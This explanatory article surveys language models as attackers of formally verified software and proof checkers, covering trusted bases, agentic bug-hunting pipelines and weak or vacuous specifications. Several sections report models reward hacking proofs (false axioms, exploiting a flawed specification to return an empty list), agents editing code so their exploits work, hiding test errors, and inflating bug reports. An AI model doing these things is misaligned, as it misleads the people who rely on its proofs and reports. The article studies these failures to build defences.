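# Language models as attackers of verified software and verification pipelines

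## Verified software, its checkers and the places an attacker can aim

Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a written specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, unlike testing, which tries only some inputs. Until recently, experts had to write these proofs by hand, so programmers have mostly used this method for code whose failure would have serious consequences, such as the C compiler CompCert or components in the Windows and Linux kernels.

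Formal verification gives a strong but narrow guarantee. It covers one formal statement about one piece of code, and it depends on tools and assumptions that are usually unproven themselves. Since 2025, researchers have used language models to look for failures in these tools and assumptions. Models asked only to write a proof have sometimes also looked for ways to avoid proving the statement.

### A specification, a proof and a checker

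Take a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers. It is the first exercise in *Getting Started with Dafny*, the beginner's guide from the Dafny project, whose programming language has a verifier built in. One solution looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

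The two lines that begin with `ensures` are the postcondition, which must hold whenever the program finishes. Here, the result must be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. A precondition is a requirement on the inputs that the caller must establish before the call and the program may then assume. `Max` needs no precondition beyond `a` and `b` being integers, but the division method in the Dafny teaching sheet *Setup & Installation* requires a nonzero divisor, and Dafny rejects any call for which it cannot prove this. The precondition and postcondition together make up the specification, a formal statement of what the program must do.

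Both lines of the postcondition are needed. Without the second, a program that returns |a| + |b| would pass, and without the first, so would a program that always returns `a`. A precondition can also be too strong. If `Max` required `a >= b`, its body could shrink to `return a` and still verify, but callers would have to work out which argument is larger. If it required both `a < b` and `b < a`, any body would verify, because no call could satisfy the precondition. An exercise on absolute values in the Dafny guide shows the same problem, since the only precondition that makes a wrong body verify also rules out every call.

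The proof for `Max` has two cases. If `a` is at least `b`, the program returns `a`, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. Otherwise `b` is larger, the program returns `b`, and the same reasoning applies. A checker is a program that examines a proof like this one and accepts or rejects it.

### Solvers and kernels

Checkers come in two main designs, and they ask for different amounts of trust.

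Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and F* (a language and proof assistant developed at Microsoft Research, Inria and elsewhere) use an automatic solver for most of their proofs, so the programmer may never see one. The Verus guide's chapter *SMT solving and automation* describes how the tool turns the program and its specification into formulas called verification conditions. If those formulas are always true, the program meets the specification. For `Max`, one formula states that if a ≥ b, then `a` satisfies the postcondition, and the other states that if a < b, then `b` does. An SMT solver called Z3, a general-purpose prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects, then tries to show that no values of `a` and `b` make either formula false.

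The translation to formulas and the solver make this convenient, but they also enlarge the part that must be trusted. A mistake in either can let a false claim through. The F* team writes in its online book that believing an F* proof means trusting the combination of F* and Z3. This is a risk because even well-tested SMT solvers have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false.

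Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants built around a small kernel. The user states a theorem about `Max` and proves it with tactics, which are programs that build a proof term piece by piece. The finished term is a complete derivation in the system's core language. The Rocq manual describes the kernel as a type checker that verifies these terms. Keeping the trusted code small and separate from the rest of the system is known as the de Bruijn criterion. A correct kernel will reject a bad term even if the tactic that produced it is enormous, buggy or malicious.

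According to *Trust*, a guide to what Lean users rely on, the argument holds in full only for proofs that the user exports and checks outside the running system. Otherwise the user also trusts Lean's parser and its elaborator, which translates what a person typed into the kernel's language. This matters because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file and can change how Lean reads it. An independent checker, a separately written kernel that rechecks exported proofs, removes some of that exposure.

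A small kernel can still contain bugs. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) reports that users of Coq found accepted proofs of False, a contradiction, at least once a year. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the claim that a `Max` which always returns zero is correct. The paper attributes most of these bugs to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between subsystems. Its count predates the use of language models to search for such bugs, so it is better read as a record of what people reported than as an estimate of how many bugs there were.

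The two designs also overlap. Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a tool called Sledgehammer that uses solvers to find proofs without requiring trust in the solvers. But Lean lets a proof rely on a calculation done by compiled code, which means the compiler must be trusted too. How much a given proof takes on trust therefore cannot be judged from the tool's name alone.

### From requirement to running program

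The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code trusted without them. Here is how both look for `Max`.

| Layer | In the example | What the proof establishes | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal requirement | "Give me the larger number" | Nothing | That this is what the user needs |
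| Formal specification | The two `ensures` lines | Nothing about the user's intent | That the lines capture the requirement |
| Code, or a model of it | The `if` statement | It meets the specification | If it is a model, that it matches the deployed code |
| Proof | The two-case argument | The claim, if the checker is sound | Any axioms or assumptions it uses |
| Checker | Verifier and solver, or kernel | Usually nothing about itself | That it accepts only valid proofs |
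| Compiler | Translation to machine code | Nothing, unless the compiler is verified | That translation preserves the program's meaning |
| Runtime | Libraries, operating system, hardware | Usually nothing | That the machine executes the program faithfully |
| Surrounding code | Whatever reads the numbers and calls `Max` | Nothing outside the boundary | That it meets preconditions and uses the result properly |

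No checker can close the gap between the first two rows. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Lean can check only whether the proof is valid. A reader can compare the requirement for `Max` with two short lines of specification. A compiler's specification has to describe the meaning of entire programming languages, so there are more places where a mistake could go unnoticed.

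Asking a model to write the specification does not remove the problem. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but correct in meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model in the test reached 34.2% on meaning. These percentages are a poor guide to how well current models write program specifications, because GPT-4o is an old model and the test used planning problems. But the same kind of error can occur in program specifications, and a checker would not flag it because the specification is still well formed.

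Projects handle the third row in one of two ways. Dafny verifies the same source text that it later compiles. In other projects, engineers write a model of the C or Rust code in the proof assistant's language and prove a theorem about the model. Suppose a version of `Max` subtracts `b` from `a` and uses the sign of the result to decide which is larger. This always works in a model that uses unbounded mathematical integers. If the deployed code uses 32-bit integers, the subtraction can overflow and flip the sign, so the program returns the smaller number even though the theorem about the model is true.

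A compiled Lean program relies on more than a Lean proof does, and *Trust* reproduces an inventory by Mario Carneiro that lists the two separately. Trusting the compiled program also means trusting Lean's compiler, which produces C, and clang and LLVM, which turn the C into an executable. It also means trusting any overrides, which are places where a different implementation replaces the Lean definition that the proof was about. All of this depends on the operating system, the firmware and the hardware.

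Such a boundary was attacked in 2011, when Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, exposed bugs in unproved parts of CompCert that made the compiler silently produce incorrect code. The Csmith paper, as quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), reports that the tool found middle-end bugs in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covers. About six CPU-years of testing also found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version of early 2011, according to the same account.

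The remaining target is the code around the verified part. The F* team describes a common pattern in which engineers verify a critical component, compile it to C and link it into a larger system. In the team's example, compilation removes the preconditions and postconditions, and the resulting C contains no extra checks for them. Omitting the checks helps speed, but if an unverified caller breaks a precondition, the proof no longer applies and there may be no sign of this at run time.

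A verified project can also contain unproved claims. The Verus guide lists their sources in *Assumptions and trusted components*. A programmer can assume a fact without proof, tell Verus to accept a function's contract without checking the body, or tell Verus to ignore a piece of code entirely. Verified code cannot call an ignored function directly, so developers often put the call inside a wrapper whose contract Verus accepts without proof. Real projects need such wrappers, and any of their contracts may be wrong.

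### Three kinds of model attacker

A model attacker is a language model, usually run as an agent with tools, that is used to find failures in software or in its verification. Separating attackers by what they control is useful because a defense against one kind may not work against another.

An attacker of finished verified software typically controls the inputs. It may read the source code, specification and proof, but it succeeds only if the running program crashes, leaks data or does something else its users did not want. Trying pairs of numbers on the verified `if` statement in `Max` would waste computing time. Better targets are a specification that omits something, a model of the program that differs from the deployed code, or an unverified parser that handles the numbers first. Flaws in any of these places can exist without contradicting the theorem.

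An attacker who targets the checker writes proof files, aiming to get it to accept a proof of False. The attack can succeed without any program misbehaving. Such a proof gives everyone who relies on the checker reason to doubt it, but does not make their existing theorems false. An honest proof may not use the faulty feature, and rechecking it with a repaired kernel can often show whether it is valid.

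A model asked to prove a theorem can also cheat. It is rewarded when the checker accepts its submission, and the checker can accept one that doesn't prove the intended theorem. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score from an automatic grader without doing the intended task. It rarely requires a kernel bug. The model can leave a gap in the proof, add a convenient axiom or, if it may edit the specification, prove something easier. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) screened models' submissions for known ways of bypassing the proof and for cheating strategies they had seen in their own experiments.

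Some people expect this to get worse as training continues. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents which must pass a formal checker during training will learn to hack it if it is weak. It adds that a model trained until it could defeat both the Lean kernel and the agents monitoring it could probably fool many people too, though it calls this a "scifi scenario". Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, shares at least the first concern. In his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he writes that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". These are forecasts, and finding a soundness bug in a mature kernel is much harder than cheating on a benchmark.

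The model's motive may not matter much to a defender. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers had agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers. The agents' own checks passed on work that was wrong. One validator reported full success although its rules allowed a spurious proof. A parser's tests passed but failed to catch three deliberately broken versions. One checker passed verification, but the code at its output boundary could print the wrong verdict. The researchers say they cannot tell honest error from gaming in their data, and their design treats both alike by counting only checks that the agent cannot influence.

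Lean's developers take a similar position in their manual. They call a proof attempt honest if it aims at a valid proof, even when it contains mistakes, and malicious if it is meant to mislead the user or exploit the system. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This probably doesn't describe what most models are doing, but it seems the right rule for choosing which checks to run, since the user cannot know in advance whether a proof attempt is honest.

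### Why the problem became pressing in 2025 and 2026

For decades the main obstacle to verified software was the labor of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now write program proofs better than earlier systems that confined a model to a hand-designed proof strategy. The F* book now has a part on working with AI agents, and its introduction, *Structure of this book*, says that they have become able to automate large program proofs, especially since late 2025. Models increasingly write the program as well. In vericoding, a model writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented an early large example, lean-zip, a compression library that a general-purpose AI converted from C and proved correct.

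A person who spent months on a proof usually wanted it to be valid and understood most of it. An agent can produce more than anyone will read. The *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* project, for example, came to 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for its verified checkers. Reviewers then rely more on the automatic verdict, while the proof's author becomes less predictable. The Lean manual lists proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions among the settings that call for its strictest checks, and in both, someone may stand to make money from a false proof.

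Finding bugs has become cheaper for much the same reason. Csmith was built specifically to test C compilers, whereas a general agent can read a specification or the source code of a kernel, guess where it might fail, write a test and run it. It can repeat this for as long as someone pays for the computing time. Most of its guesses may be wrong, but that hardly matters if a failed attempt costs little and one success exposes a flaw that affects every user of the tool.

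Researchers have published few tests of this kind on verification systems, at least in the neighboring field that Dantas and colleagues surveyed. They reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for the plans of AI agents, and concluded that adversarial evaluation of these systems is "systematically absent from the literature". They compared seven of the systems by the safety problems each addresses and marked only one, Meta's LlamaFirewall, as explicitly evaluated against adversaries. They propose attacking the entire pipeline, from collecting requirements and translating them into specifications to enforcing the result. A test confined to one component could miss an input that corrupts the specification before verification begins.

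The survey is indirect evidence about verified software. It mostly covers studies of whether an agent's planned actions obey a rule, and its main search, in May 2026, was not designed to find attacks on proof assistants or verified programs. The search also missed papers in its own field. When the team repeated it in September, three reviewers agreed on 11 relevant papers that were not in the original collection, ten of them old enough to have been found the first time. The search therefore can't support a claim as strong as "systematically absent". The papers the team reviewed do seem to support the narrower finding that developers of these systems seldom reported attacking their own verification pipeline from end to end.

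## How models are set to attack verified code and how their reports are checked

The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs AI agents against software that the network depends on, including some formally verified code. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the foundation's Protocol Security team runs this work and decides which of the agents' reports to believe. The agents found real bugs, but distinguishing these from plausible false reports took much more work than finding them.

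The team has made one of these bugs public. It let a remote attacker crash programs that use gossipsub, part of the messaging layer between Ethereum nodes. The public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-34219* (OSV, 2026) traces the crash to unchecked arithmetic on a time value. This is ordinary networking code, and Baxevanis names no bug that the agents found in verified code, so the account is better evidence about the method than about how well verified software resists attack.

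### From a codebase to a testable claim

Many agents work on one target in parallel, without a central program to hand out tasks. Each agent claims a task by writing it in a shared repository, does the work and saves the result there.

The work has four stages, beginning with reconnaissance. An agent studies the places where an attacker could send in data and writes testable hypotheses. A usable hypothesis names a field that the code trusts past some point, the property it should keep, a way it might lose that property and the proof that would settle the question. "Audit the decoder" would be too vague. In the hunting stage, an agent takes one hypothesis, traces the code path and tries to build a reproducer, a self-contained test that triggers the failure. Gap-filling agents then review what the team accepted and rejected, write the next hypotheses and track coverage to avoid repeated searches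 of the same code. Finally, validation agents independently recheck each candidate and remove duplicates, and a person makes the final decision about what is real and what to disclose.

Baxevanis says that a similar pipeline at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare helped shape this one. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), such narrow tasks help because one agent session on a 100,000-line repository may usefully cover only 0.1% of it before the model runs out of room for more text. Cloudflare also gives its validating agent a different prompt and no way to file its own findings, so its only job is to try to disprove existing ones.

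An agent in the Ethereum team's system must fill in six fields for each candidate. The last column of the table below illustrates them with the faulty `Max` from the previous section, which compares two 32-bit numbers by subtracting them.

| Field | What the agent must state | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A component and an entry point that an attacker can reach | The compiled `Max`, called on numbers from a network request |
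| Invariant | The property that must hold | The result is at least as large as both inputs |
| Mechanism | The specific way it might break | The subtraction overflows and flips the sign |
| Success | An observable proof of the failure | The program returns the smaller number |
| Reproducer | A self-contained artifact that runs against the real code | A test that sends such a pair to the shipped program |
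| Dedup | A key that keeps two agents from chasing the same bug | `Max`, comparison, overflow |

### What settles a claim

A fuzzer, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, returns a crash and a record of where it happened. An agent also returns a chain of function calls, a description of the damage and a suggested severity. A model can write this just as fluently when there is no bug, so the write-up is not evidence that the bug exists. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs will report some even if the code has none. The Ethereum team therefore counts a candidate as a finding only when its reproducer works against the real code and runs for someone who didn't write it.

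The evidence a reproducer must provide depends on the claim. To confirm a crash, a reviewer builds the program as it ships, sends the input through an entry point an attacker could use, and checks whether the program crashes. The fuzzing of the verified library lean-zip relied on such crashes.

A counterexample to a specification is an input that meets the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. A reviewer can confirm it by running the program and evaluating the postcondition on the result. A valid proof rules out counterexamples in the code it covers, so a confirmed one means that the running program differs from the verified one, that the proof relied on a false assumption, or that the checker accepted a bad proof. The reviewer has to do more work to find out which of these happened.

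Category Labs, which verifies parts of the Monad blockchain, describes one way to get counterexamples. Engineers derive a simple reference program from the specification and compare it with the production code. When the two disagree, the cause may be a bug in the production code, an error in the reference program or an unwritten invariant.

Such comparisons miss mistakes that both sides share. Ethereum has several independently written client programs, and Shastry, in *Trust No Single Witness*, points out that comparing them won't reveal an error if all their developers misread a rule in the same way. Shastry, who works on the same foundation team, describes using language models to turn the prose of Ethereum proposals into executable properties. Each client can then be checked against a property directly, and can fail it even if all the clients agree with each other.

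A proof of False that the checker accepts needs the least interpretation. The reviewer reruns the file on a clean copy of the checker and looks at which axioms the proof uses, since the kernel accepts axioms without proof. The Ethereum Foundation's review of Lean proofs for SP1, a virtual machine, notes that a theorem is only as trustworthy as the axioms it depends on. If the file's author added a false axiom, a contradiction can follow by ordinary logic without any bug in the kernel. The searches of the Rocq and Lean kernels looked for contradictions that don't depend on an added false axiom.

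### Tests and proofs that pass for the wrong reason

A reproducer can run without demonstrating a real vulnerability. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Agents also wrote tests that only confirmed expected behavior, for instance that a function for executing commands executes commands. Cloudflare now requires an agent to state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before filing a report. The agent's test must also work on the unedited code.

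Baxevanis lists three recurring kinds of false positive. In one, an integer overflow crashes the program only in a debug build, which contains extra checks for developers. In the version that users run, the number wraps around without a crash. In another, the reproducer builds an internal value by hand that no real input could produce, because earlier code rejects it on every path open to an attacker.

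The other recurring false positive is a proof that passes but doesn't establish the property the team intended. The theorem may be weaker than that property, or it may hold no matter what the code does, as it did for `Max` with a contradictory precondition.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve each of the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark ten times by writing Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

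One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification file defines "maximum" correctly, but the program's contract never uses the definition. In another, the contract uses the definition, but the definition allows any nonnegative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes verification.

The 1.9% figure does not measure the share of meaningful proofs. Vempaty and colleagues warn that their check rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the program and accepts an empty named definition. They also copied their prompt from an earlier project, and the example in the prompt was a method with no postcondition. The result probably reflects the example's format more than the model's ability.

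Software can catch some vacuous proofs. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, replace the conclusion of a Lean theorem with an opaque, unrelated statement and test whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. They added the check after a model rated one of their formal statements as faithful to its source even though the statement's assumptions were contradictory. The check won't catch a theorem that is merely too weak, since the proof of such a theorem does depend on its conclusion.

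Mei and Douglas also compared their combined method, which uses model review, numerical tests and vacuity checks, with GPT-5.5 judging alone. They tested both on 471 statements, mostly about special functions in mathematics. Of the statements GPT-5.5 accepted, 15.7% were wrong, compared with 4.8% for the combined method. But the combined method flagged 45.1% of the correct statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5, so it left more for people to review.

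*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) uses a more specialized screen, a script that searches Rocq files for five known patterns, including a condition that is always false and a theorem about an empty set of cases. The script also rejects any file in which the specification has changed. A pattern search is easy to run but finds only tricks that someone has seen before.

### How many reports hold up

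Most of the Ethereum team's candidates are wrong, duplicates or out of scope. For each of the rest, the team asks whether an attacker can reach the bug in a normal configuration, and how the resources the attacker needs compare with the harm to the network. Shastry describes a confirmed bug that let a single node deny service to another. The team rejected the report as out of scope because the attack would use about as much of the attacker's resources as of the victim's.

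The agents' own severity ratings are unreliable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 suspected bugs in open-source software that the model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

Baxevanis publishes no acceptance rates, arguing that they would reflect the particular target more than the method. Baxevanis does say that almost no reports about mature, heavily audited code survive checking, while more survive for less-explored code and for formally verified code. Baxevanis's explanation for verified code is that the machine-checked proof covers a model, and people only assume that the deployed bytecode, the code that the network executes, matches it.

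This observation is hard to weigh without numbers. Verified code that few people have audited might well yield more bugs than old code that many people have audited, whatever the proof covers. The comparison doesn't show that verification makes code less safe, and the reason given would not apply to a proof about the deployed bytecode.

The paper on Anthropic's property-based testing agent gives the numbers that the Ethereum account lacks, but for ordinary Python code. A property-based test states something that should hold for all valid inputs, such as that decoding an encoded value returns the original, and a tool then searches for a counterexample. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 read code and documentation, inferred properties, tested them and decided whether each failure was a bug.

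The agent produced 984 reports on 100 packages, at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Before the two discussed their disagreements, their agreement was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

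The researchers then had the model rank all the reports with an improved rubric. Of the 21 with the top score, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. Baxevanis cites the share that were valid, "about 86 percent", to show the value of ranking and expert review. That figure comes from only 21 of the 984 reports. If roughly half of all the reports were valid, hundreds of real bugs scored lower.

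The agent also had to work out what the developers intended. It reported that a function in the python-dateutil package returned Easter dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the function supports different calendars, something that rerunning the test could not have shown.

A test can also miss a real bug. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, describe a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that hid errors. When the agent reviewed its work, it removed the wrapper, and the test exposed a bug.

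More recent results look better. By November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real, including bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The program prioritizes the most severe findings, so a smaller share of the unreviewed candidates may be real. Cloudflare tunes its agents to over-report, and about 12,057 of their 20,799 raw candidates (58%) passed validation by another agent backed by mechanical checks. These rates can't be applied to verified code, where a reviewer may also have to judge whether a theorem means anything.

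### Bugs the agents miss

According to Baxevanis, a single agent session is bad at finding bugs in which every step is valid and only the order is wrong. A contract might handle a deposit, a transfer and a withdrawal correctly one at a time but lose track of the balance when they come in an unusual order. Proofs about each operation can also leave such bugs undetected unless the specification includes a property that every sequence must preserve.

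For these bugs the team uses a stateful test harness, a program that runs many sequences of operations and checks the system's state as it goes. The agents suggest which sequences to try. Baxevanis warns that an agent used in place of the harness misses "the most expensive bugs there are".

Agents also describe call chains that look reachable but aren't, and success on one codebase doesn't reliably predict success on another. Baxevanis cites tests by Stanislav Fort in which a model that can recover a full exploit chain in one codebase may fail at basic data tracing in another. Some of these limits may not last. Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one working exploit, while earlier models found many of the same bugs but couldn't connect them. Combining bugs is a different skill from spotting a harmful order of valid steps, but the two are similar enough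 that relying on a fixed list of weaknesses is risky.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many bugs the agents miss. Cloudflare found that a single run of its early audit prompt caught only about half the bugs that repeated runs did, and that these tended to be the simpler ones. It doesn't claim a rate of missed bugs for its full system, because no one has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. A team can still test its agents on known bugs, and *Monad Bugfinder*, from Monad Foundation, describes doing this with confirmed bug bounty reports. Baxevanis counts a hard search that finds nothing as a real result, but how reassuring that result is depends on how good the searcher is. Category Labs, for example, reports that its formal verification of Monad found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

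## Wrong programs that meet their specification

If a specification is wrong, a wrong program can have a valid proof, and nobody has to trick the checker or add an axiom.

A verifier cannot detect a wrong program that meets its specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a program as the set of input-output pairs it produces and a specification as the set of pairs it allows. Verification proves that the specification allows every pair the program produces. It never checks the reverse, so the specification may also allow pairs that no correct program would produce.

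### Weak, infeasible and vacuous specifications

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for specifications of deterministic programs. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition for an input x. A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every input the precondition permits. It is weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some permitted input, and infeasible if A(x) is empty for some permitted input. It is vacuous if the precondition permits no input, as in the contradictory version of `Max`.

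A strong specification in this sense is usually good, but a specification can be too strong. Its precondition may exclude too many inputs, as in the version of `Max` that required `a >= b`, or its postcondition may rule out correct outputs. Verification does fail if the postcondition rules out what the program returns, but the failure looks the same as one caused by a bug in the program.

A specification can have a postcondition that is too weak and a precondition that is too strong. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification for this method that the verifier accepted without errors. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter produce some uppercase letter, so a program that returned "Q" for every input would satisfy it. The precondition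 excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

Weak specifications also occur in serious systems. Silva and colleagues cite a study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this, so the system still verified after the researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to verify.

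### The empty list in LC0033

Task LC0033 of the vericoding benchmark was meant to ask for a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. Given [5, 3, 5], it should return [3, 5]. Bursuc and colleagues print the specification, which relates the input `l` to the output `result`:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

The last line requires the output to be in order. The line above it requires that every integer x be in the output if and only if x is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model submitted a function that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof.

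Here is the first line for the input [5, 3, 5] and an empty output:

| x | x is in the output | x is in the input | x occurs once in the output | Right side of ↔ | Whole condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | False | True | False | False | True |
| 5 | False | True | False | False | True |
| Any other integer | False | False | False | False | True |

Both sides of the ↔ are false for every x, so the condition holds. An empty list is also sorted, so the output passes.

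The mistake is putting `result.count x = 1` on the right of the ↔, where it weakens the requirement that input values appear in the output. The right-to-left direction now says that if x is in the input and occurs once in the output, then x is in the output, which is true of any output. Only the left-to-right direction constrains the output, by forbidding duplicates and values that were not in the input. The specification therefore accepts [], [3], [5] and [3, 5]. For an input with k different values, it accepts 2ᵏ outputs, only one of which is correct.

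A corrected version separates the two requirements:

```
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧
(∀ x, x ∈ result → result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

The empty list now fails at x = 3, which is in the input but not in the output. Only [3, 5] passes. The specification is also strong, because two ordered lists with the same members and no duplicates must be identical. Moving a parenthesis in the original would not have been enough, because if the count condition applied to every x outside the ↔, every integer would have to occur once in a finite list, which no program could achieve.

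It is debatable whether the model cheated. In the main experiments, Bursuc and colleagues gave models the formal specification without a description in words, and the empty list satisfies that specification. The task file also has an example with nine numbers in the input and six in the expected output, which would have exposed the error. But the example is in a comment, which Lean ignores, and the researchers withheld such tests from the models to prevent them from writing code to fit the tests.

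### The benchmark and its defective specifications

The full benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. After compilation, formatting and quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments. Bursuc and colleagues drew on programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library for Python. They also wrote tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. They removed existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate many specifications from one language to another.

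Nine general-purpose models from 2025 then tried to write the missing code and proofs. They had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny, with 67.5%, and GPT-5 in Verus and Lean, with 30.9% and 17.9%. The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. The models together solved 41.8% of those tasks, and some of that higher rate probably reflects easier theorems rather than better programs.

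The researchers also added written descriptions to the tasks from one source, but this did not significantly improve the success rate. That is unsurprising, since a program can receive full marks without doing what the description asks.

To see how often a success meant little, the researchers read five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. One specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, required only that the output have the right length. In another task, the Dafny original lacked definitions for some functions that read the input. The model translating it into Verus made those functions return the word "dummy" and replaced the condition for valid input with "true".

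These percentages come from a small sample of tasks that a model solved. A model cannot solve a task whose specification is infeasible, so the sample excludes such tasks, and the share of defective specifications in the whole benchmark may be higher. The researchers knowingly included incomplete and inconsistent specifications because repairing specifications is part of verification work.

### VeriScale turns wrong programs into tests

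A model that can find the empty-list answer can also be used to search for others like it. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for VERINA, a benchmark of Lean tasks in which models write specifications as well as code. VERINA scores a specification by checking whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. It had about 13 wrong outputs per task on average, many of them easy to reject.

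VeriScale, released in May 2026, works in six steps:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex suggests inputs for each task, and a program makes random changes to them to produce many more.
2. The benchmark's own precondition separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones. The benchmark's reference program supplies the correct output for each permitted input.
3. Six mostly older models write specifications for the task.
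4. GPT-5.3-Codex studies these specifications and writes adversarial implementations, which are wrong programs designed to satisfy them. If it fails, the system removes conditions from the benchmark's specification to create an easier target.
5. The system runs the adversarial implementations on the permitted inputs. It keeps an output as a new test if the output differs from the correct one and a model-written postcondition accepts it.
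6. A final step selects a smaller set of tests that still exposes the adversarial implementations.

If LC0033 went through this process, the function that returns the empty list would be an adversarial implementation. Its output for [5, 3, 5] would become a test, and any later specification with the same flaw would fail that test.

The last step matters because some inputs reveal little. In a list-sorting task, the input [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] exposes six of seven adversarial implementations. The seventh reverses the list, which happens to sort this input.

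The expanded benchmark has an average of 1,114 wrong outputs per task and cost $58.89 in model fees to build. All eight models tested scored lower on it, both for writing specifications and for writing code. GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.78% to 44.44% for specifications and from 96.83% to 86.24% for code. The smaller version produced similar drops and added 38% to the time needed to score specifications, compared with 80% for the full version.

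Some checks in VERINA end without a verdict, so a model's score has a lower and an upper bound. The tests also narrowed the gap between these bounds, from 13.23 to 4.76 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7.

The new scores could still be too high, since a specification may have a weakness that no adversarial implementation exploited. They could also be too low, because VeriScale treats the reference program as correct. It would count a right answer as wrong if the reference program had an error or if the task had several acceptable answers.

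### Other measures of strength

Spec-Harness gives Java specifications four scores, which show separately whether the precondition and the postcondition reject valid behavior or admit invalid behavior. The tests come from runs of a reference program, along with altered inputs and outputs. For each test, Spec-Harness uses the verifier to check the precondition or postcondition on a small stub without the original code, and counts only results that the verifier can prove.

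Separate scores help an agent decide what to repair. An older measure introduces small faults into a program and counts how many cause verification to fail. It gave the case-swapping specification 0.36. Removing the overly strong precondition fixed one of the two defects but raised the score only to 0.39. Misu and colleagues found that Codex, Claude Code and their own agent wrote adequate specifications for more tasks with feedback from Spec-Harness.

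They also examined 14,936 specifications that had passed the verifier, and 22.7% had no postcondition. That share depended heavily on the generation method, at 35.7% for one family of prompts and 2.6% for another. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Most of the models in this comparison were old by late 2026, so the figures are better evidence of the limits of verification as a measure than of how current models perform.

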